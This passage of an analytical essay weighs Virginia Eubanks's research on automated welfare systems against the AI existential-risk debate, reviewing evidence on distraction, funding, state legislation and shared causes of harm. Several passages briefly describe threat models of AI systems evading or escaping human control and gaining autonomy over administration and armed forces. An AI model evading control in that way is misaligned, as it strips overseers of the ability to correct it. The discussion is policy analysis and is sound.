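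In the essay, O'Neil sorts futurists by whether they expect a "singularity", a sudden leap in technology that transforms existence, and whether they are worried. She places the rationalist writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and parts of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money, among those who expect a singularity and fear it. She finds them sympathetic but "woefully simplistic regarding current human problems". She puts herself among those who expect no singularity but are worried anyway.

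O'Neil accepts that self-aware machines have a small but positive chance of going wrong. But she argues that a worker stuck in a bad job does not care whether a superintelligence or Starbucks's scheduling software keeps them there. That is persuasive if advanced AI merely continues what employers and governments already do, but it fails if the AI kills the worker.

Her critics noticed that she says more about futurists than about their arguments. Slate Star Codex's *In Favor Of Futurism Being About The Future* (2017), a blog post from five days later, complains that she tells readers what to think about the future without making a real argument for it. *Defense against discourse* makes a similar complaint but finds her approach "sad but reasonable" because, on its reading, she does not think futurists' stated arguments are what matters. The objection is sound as far as existential risk goes,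 because the fact that rich men enjoy a theory is a reason to check it carefully but cannot show that it is false.

### What sets Eubanks apart

Many viewers first met these four researchers together in *Coded Bias* (2020), a documentary by Shalini Kantayya. The film follows Buolamwini from her discovery about face recognition to her campaign for legislation, and the others broaden the story beyond faces. The grouping makes sense, since all four reject the idea that a computer's decision is neutral because a computer made it. But the film's title fits Buolamwini's work better than Eubanks's, because it suggests that the code is the problem.

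A company can fix the fault that Buolamwini and Gebru measured in *Gender Shades* by making its software more accurate for darker-skinned women, though other objections to face recognition would remain. No comparable fix would satisfy Eubanks, because her main objection does not depend on bias. Noble has moved in the same direction. She told My Robot Teacher that if she could rewrite parts of *Algorithms of Oppression*, she would say more plainly that nobody can remove bias from technology, and that trying is probably not worthwhile. She would rather ask what a system is biased towards.

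Eubanks also begins with class, whereas Buolamwini and Noble begin with race and gender. O'Neil writes about class too, but mostly through hiring, insurance, policing and other areas where people of all incomes are scored. Eubanks concentrates on the welfare state, where people cannot switch to another provider. She also covers a much longer period. In *Automating Inequality*, she calls the new tools "more evolution than revolution" and traces the thinking behind them to the 1820s.

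That history makes her work awkward support for the view that AI policy should start from present harms. If Indiana's software continued two centuries of harsh poor relief, the remedy may lie in Medicaid rules, appeal rights and the number of caseworkers, most of which are outside AI policy. The rules that Buolamwini wants for face recognition, for example, would not have helped Omega Young.

Eubanks's background is also relevant to a disagreement about how the two camps arose. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas describe AI ethics and AI safety as overlapping communities. Tensions between them became widely known in March 2023, after the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. That July, in a post that OODA Loop excerpted, Bender objected to journalists calling this a "schism" because the word implies that the two were once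 a single group. Eubanks's career supports Bender's objection, because she came to the subject through welfare-rights organising and had no earlier community of AI researchers to break away from.

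## Does concern about existential risk draw attention away from the harms she describes?

The distraction claim holds that talk of extinction causes the public, donors or legislators to do less about harms like those in *Automating Inequality* than they otherwise would. It may be true of only some of these groups, since voters can worry about two dangers at once but a legislature may not have time for a second bill. Testing the claim therefore requires separate evidence on public concern, funding and legislation, including an estimate in each case of what would have happened with less talk of extinction.

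*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) challenges a common version of the claim, in which talk of extinction feeds hype and investment that push present harms aside. It offers a simpler explanation for the timing, in which the AI boom led to the talk of extinction rather than the reverse. ChatGPT drew interest and investment to AI, and faster development then made more people worry about extinction.

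### Public concern

The best test of public concern is Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter, though not every experiment included all three ratings.

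The catastrophe headlines raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capacity to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 and 0.12 points, though the 0.12-point increase is not significant after correction for the number of tests.

One result did suggest distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference just short of significance after correction (p = 0.051). In the third and largest experiment, such readers rated it 0.11 points higher (p = 0.45). Those last figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so the third experiment would probably have detected a 0.42-point drop.

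*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a blog post, goes too far in concluding from the paper that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Participants saw five headlines in one sitting, whereas the claim concerns years of news coverage. They could also rate both dangers highly, but a newspaper has limited space on its front page. Hoes herself was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments do not show what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulation.

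People's behaviour outside the experiments supports the same conclusion, but more weakly. Google searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" were higher after extinction risk reached the headlines in spring 2023 than in the months before, and critics such as Whittaker and Bender gained Twitter followers faster. But interest in AI as a whole was growing, so these topics might have grown more without competition from existential risk. When general interest in AI is adjusted for, more searches for existential risk were associated with slightly fewer searches for copyright, slightly more for Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League, and no clear change for most other topics. The adjustment is crude, because many other events could have affected the searches.

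Some campaigners worry that warnings about extinction attract too little attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that these warnings have failed to produce lasting public pressure for AI governance. They tested messages on 1,063 people and report that concern rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health instead. That list does not include lost welfare benefits, and Hoes and Gilardi do not discuss welfare systems either. The people Eubanks writes about may get little public attention whichever danger is in the news.

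### Money

AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates automated decisions, thinks the distribution of money is skewed. Its paper *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) cites a 2023 estimate that Open Philanthropy, a large American foundation, had directed $336 million to AI safety research. The figure covers only one donor and doesn't show where the money would have gone otherwise. Open Philanthropy has its roots in effective altruism, so without AI safety it might well have spent more on pandemics or global health than on welfare rights.

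Well-known groups that work on present harms did not lose their funding when extinction risk became prominent. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, an increase from about $114,000 a year to $443,000. The foundation's support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Timnit Gebru founded, rose from roughly $333,000 a year to $550,000. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on current harms, though without a timetable.

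These grants rule out little more than an immediate collapse in funding. Foundations often plan grants many months ahead, and donors would drop famous organisations last. The grants also don't show what happened to legal aid offices, which do much of the work of getting people's benefits back. Even if AI safety took no money from other causes, it may still receive more than its share, as AlgorithmWatch says.

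### How many people are exposed?

Kevin De Liban, the lawyer from the Arkansas home-care case, has since founded TechTonic Justice, an organisation that works with low-income people affected by AI. Its November 2024 report, *Inescapable AI*, estimates that 92 million low-income Americans have some basic part of their lives decided by AI.

The number is the count of everyone in the fifty states whom TechTonic Justice classes as low-income, meaning below twice the federal poverty line. TechTonic Justice uses a broad definition of AI and counts how many of these people encounter it in each area of life. It finds 73 million in Medicaid, 42 million in food stamps, 39.8 million in housing and at least 32.4 million at work. The groups overlap, and it concludes that essentially every low-income person belongs to at least one.

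This total counts everyone exposed to the decisions, whether or not they were harmed. A woman whose Medicaid renewal goes through correctly counts the same as one who loses her coverage, and *Inescapable AI* acknowledges in its executive summary that the decisions "may not be universally negative". The areas also differ greatly in size. Child welfare models like Allegheny County's account for at least 72,000 children, less than 0.1 per cent of the total.

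Counts of actual errors are smaller but much more troubling. Michigan's automated unemployment system, MiDAS, accused more than 40,000 people of misrepresentation in its first two years, and the state demanded about five times what it had paid them. According to News From The States, the state's auditor general later reviewed 22,000 cases marked as fraud and found that more than 20,000 of them (93%) were not fraud. Michigan now uses AI to help process food stamp applications.

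Other states are moving in the same direction. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) reports that Florida's 2027 budget includes an AI system to check eligibility for food stamps, and that New Hampshire is working with Google's Gemini on unemployment claims. In 2027 Medicaid and food stamps will also have stricter work requirements and more frequent eligibility checks, giving states more paperwork to automate. The extra checks will also give people more chances to lose benefits over a missed form, as people did in Indiana.

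### Legislation

The new laws on frontier AI (the most advanced general-purpose models) do almost nothing for the people Eubanks describes. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a database copy of the act, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations that helps someone make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or evades control. New York's RAISE Act uses nearly the same definition and the same threshold, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley.

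Indiana's workflow queue would fall far below that threshold, and a million separate denials would not count as a single incident. But a law that omits these harms has not necessarily displaced one that would have covered them. The table compares the two frontier acts with four measures on automated decisions about public benefits.

| Measure | Outcome | Main provision |
|---|---|---|
| New York law on state agencies | Governor signed it, December 2024 | No automated decisions on unemployment benefits or child care assistance without consistent human monitoring |
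| California SB 53 | Governor signed it, September 2025 | Safety frameworks and incident reports for frontier models |
| California AB 1018 | Sponsor postponed it, September 2025 | Notice to people when automated systems help make important decisions about them |
| New York RAISE Act | Governor signed final version, March 2026 | Safety frameworks and incident reports for frontier models |
| California SB 1248 | Committee held it, May 2026 | No denial of benefits by a state agency on a system's output alone, with exceptions |
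| Colorado SB 26-189 | Governor signed it, May 2026 | Notice, correction of data and human review after an adverse decision |

California fits the distraction claim best, since SB 53 became law in the same month that AB 1018 stalled. However, CalMatters (2025) reports that the sponsor postponed AB 1018 to allow more talks with the governor and with more than 70 opponents. The bill also covered landlords, schools, employers and insurers as well as government agencies. SB 1248, whose committee history appears in LegiScan's *CA SB1248* (2026), dealt only with state agencies, but ArcaMax lists three powerful labour organisations among its opponents. Bills like these create duties for many organisations, whereas SB 53 puts its main duties on a handful of companies with annual revenue above $500 million. That difference could explain the results in California even if the bills did not compete for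 attention.

New York's laws count against the claim. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law on state agencies (Insurance Journal, 2024) about a year before she first signed the RAISE Act. The RAISE Act is also unusual. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* notes that most state AI laws and proposals deal with bias, discrimination or consumer deception. In 2026 seven new state laws limited how health insurers use AI, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026). Alabama's law stops insurers from leaving coverage decisions to AI alone.

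The evidence from national and international politics is more mixed. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, the main American policy to follow that spring's warnings about extinction, covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. At Britain's AI Safety Summit a few days later, three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk. The organisers said that bias and job losses were better handled through domestic policy and existing international work. That is reasonable for a summit, but it helps only if the domestic work goes ahead. In the United States, the Trump administration later rescinded Biden's guidance, as De Liban complained in Common Dreams.

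Colorado's act shows that attention to these harms does not by itself produce strong protections. CBS News (2026) reports that legislators had been working to revise the state's 2024 AI law since it passed. The replacement explicitly covers eligibility for public benefits, but Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* provides for human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". It exempts technology used to prevent fraud, so the software that flagged California's unemployment claims would probably be exempt. Claimants can ask to have a wrong fact corrected, but not a prediction or score. The duties apply to any "person doing business in Colorado", which leaves some doubt about whether a state benefits agency has to comply. Only the attorney general can enforce them.

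### Room for both?

Brauner and Chan (2023) argue in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that present harms and extinction risk have common causes, so work on one can help with the other. This gives people in AI safety a better reply to the charge of distraction than saying that nobody has proved it. Brauner and Chan had both volunteered to help write the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction and gather signatures for it.

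Brauner and Chan say one common cause is that nobody knows how to make AI systems reliably do what their designers intend. They describe a health care algorithm that used past spending as a stand-in for medical need, and so discriminated against Black patients because the health system had spent less on them. Another cause is competition combined with weak accountability, which leads organisations to deploy systems before they are safe. In the Netherlands, the tax authority replaced human judgment with risk profiles in the name of efficiency, and wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud. Brauner and Chan want independent audits, human oversight of critical decisions, public control over computing power, and more money for research on safety and social effects.

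The argument fits Allegheny County well, since the model there predicts a child's removal as a stand-in for abuse. It fits Indiana less well, because the state chose rules that cut off people's benefits over a missing signature, and the software applied them. An audit that counted wrongful denials would have helped, but government monitoring of computing power would never have detected such a simple system.

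Brauner and Chan also compare AI to climate policy, which has to deal with air pollution now and worse weather later. The comparison shows that one field can include both concerns, but they may still compete for attention. Air pollution still contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide, yet climate change gets far more publicity.

Critics in AI ethics reply that compatible aims still compete for limited time. The Noema essay on extinction risk argued that people and institutions have finite attention, and that people look to one another to decide where to direct it. Loi and colleagues accept that near-term and long-term work could in theory inform each other, but say they cannot if one side relies on the kind of arithmetic about future lives that O'Neil rejects. Brauner and Chan do not rely on it, because they worry about systems that might arrive within 20 years.

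AlgorithmWatch takes a position between the two camps. It says it takes long-term risks seriously and objects only to making artificial general intelligence, AI with general cognitive abilities, the sole focus. It also suggests that human rights violations could erode democracy until countries can no longer cooperate against existential threats. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) likewise argues that the social and political effects of existing AI could make other existential risks worse. Neither source estimates how likely this is, so these links are possibilities that still need evidence.

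Bristow and colleagues find that the two communities already support many of the same policies and share a distrust of technology companies. They trace much of the quarrel to a single disagreement over how likely AI is to escape human control. Many other disputes follow from it, including how far money for one cause comes at the expense of the other. So better data on grants or headlines may not end the argument, because someone who thinks extinction by AI is impossible will regard any money spent on preventing it as wasted, even if it took nothing from other causes.

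### Hype and control

Critics often support the distraction claim by arguing that AI's abilities are limited. Hanna and Bender, for example, treat warnings of extinction as hype partly because they think language models cannot reason. That premise no longer holds, because in 2026 AI systems solved mathematical problems that researchers had failed to solve for decades. Companies may still exaggerate dangers for commercial reasons, and a system that reasons well will not necessarily escape control. But critics who want to dismiss the danger now need an argument that doesn't depend on AI being weak.

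The same critics often also argue that harm depends on who controls a system and who can contest its decisions. De Liban makes this argument in Common Dreams. He writes that a biased or careless caseworker can hurt a few hundred people, but an error in shared software can reach millions. Those people may not know that software was involved, and its apparent sophistication can make a budget cut look like an objective finding about what they need. Arkansas officials could not explain their own system. De Liban told Axios that the state went more than a year and a half without anyone on staff who understood how the algorithm worked.

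The harms Eubanks describes can occur even when AI is capable. A more capable system might make fewer mistakes, but its decisions could be harder for a claimant to challenge, and a government that wanted to cut benefits could do so more efficiently. Eubanks's evidence supports this argument. Omega Young won her benefits appeal the day after she died, and families in Allegheny County cannot contest their scores because they are not allowed to see them.

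The argument also lends some support to a worry within AI safety that people will hand over decisions they cannot later take back. Brauner and Chan describe how competition might push organisations to replace workers with AI and give the systems more autonomy, until they run much of a society's industry, administration and armed forces. Bristow and colleagues report that both camps fear design flaws will become harder to reverse over time.

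Welfare agencies already show a mild form of this dependence. Senator Christopher Cabaldon, who wrote California's SB 1248, wanted a person involved whenever an agency rejected an application, but he also said that without automation, the county offices that decide eligibility for the state's Medicaid programme "would be completely overwhelmed", ArcaMax reports. California could switch the system off, but people would then wait much longer for health insurance.

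Eubanks's evidence supports only part of the AI safety concern, because officials in her cases could have reversed the decisions. Even so, the harms she describes and the risks that concern safety researchers call for overlapping practical precautions. De Liban told Axios that states should either vet these technologies properly or run their programmes in "a lower-tech way". The lower-tech option is available only while states still employ people who know how to run the programmes that way.
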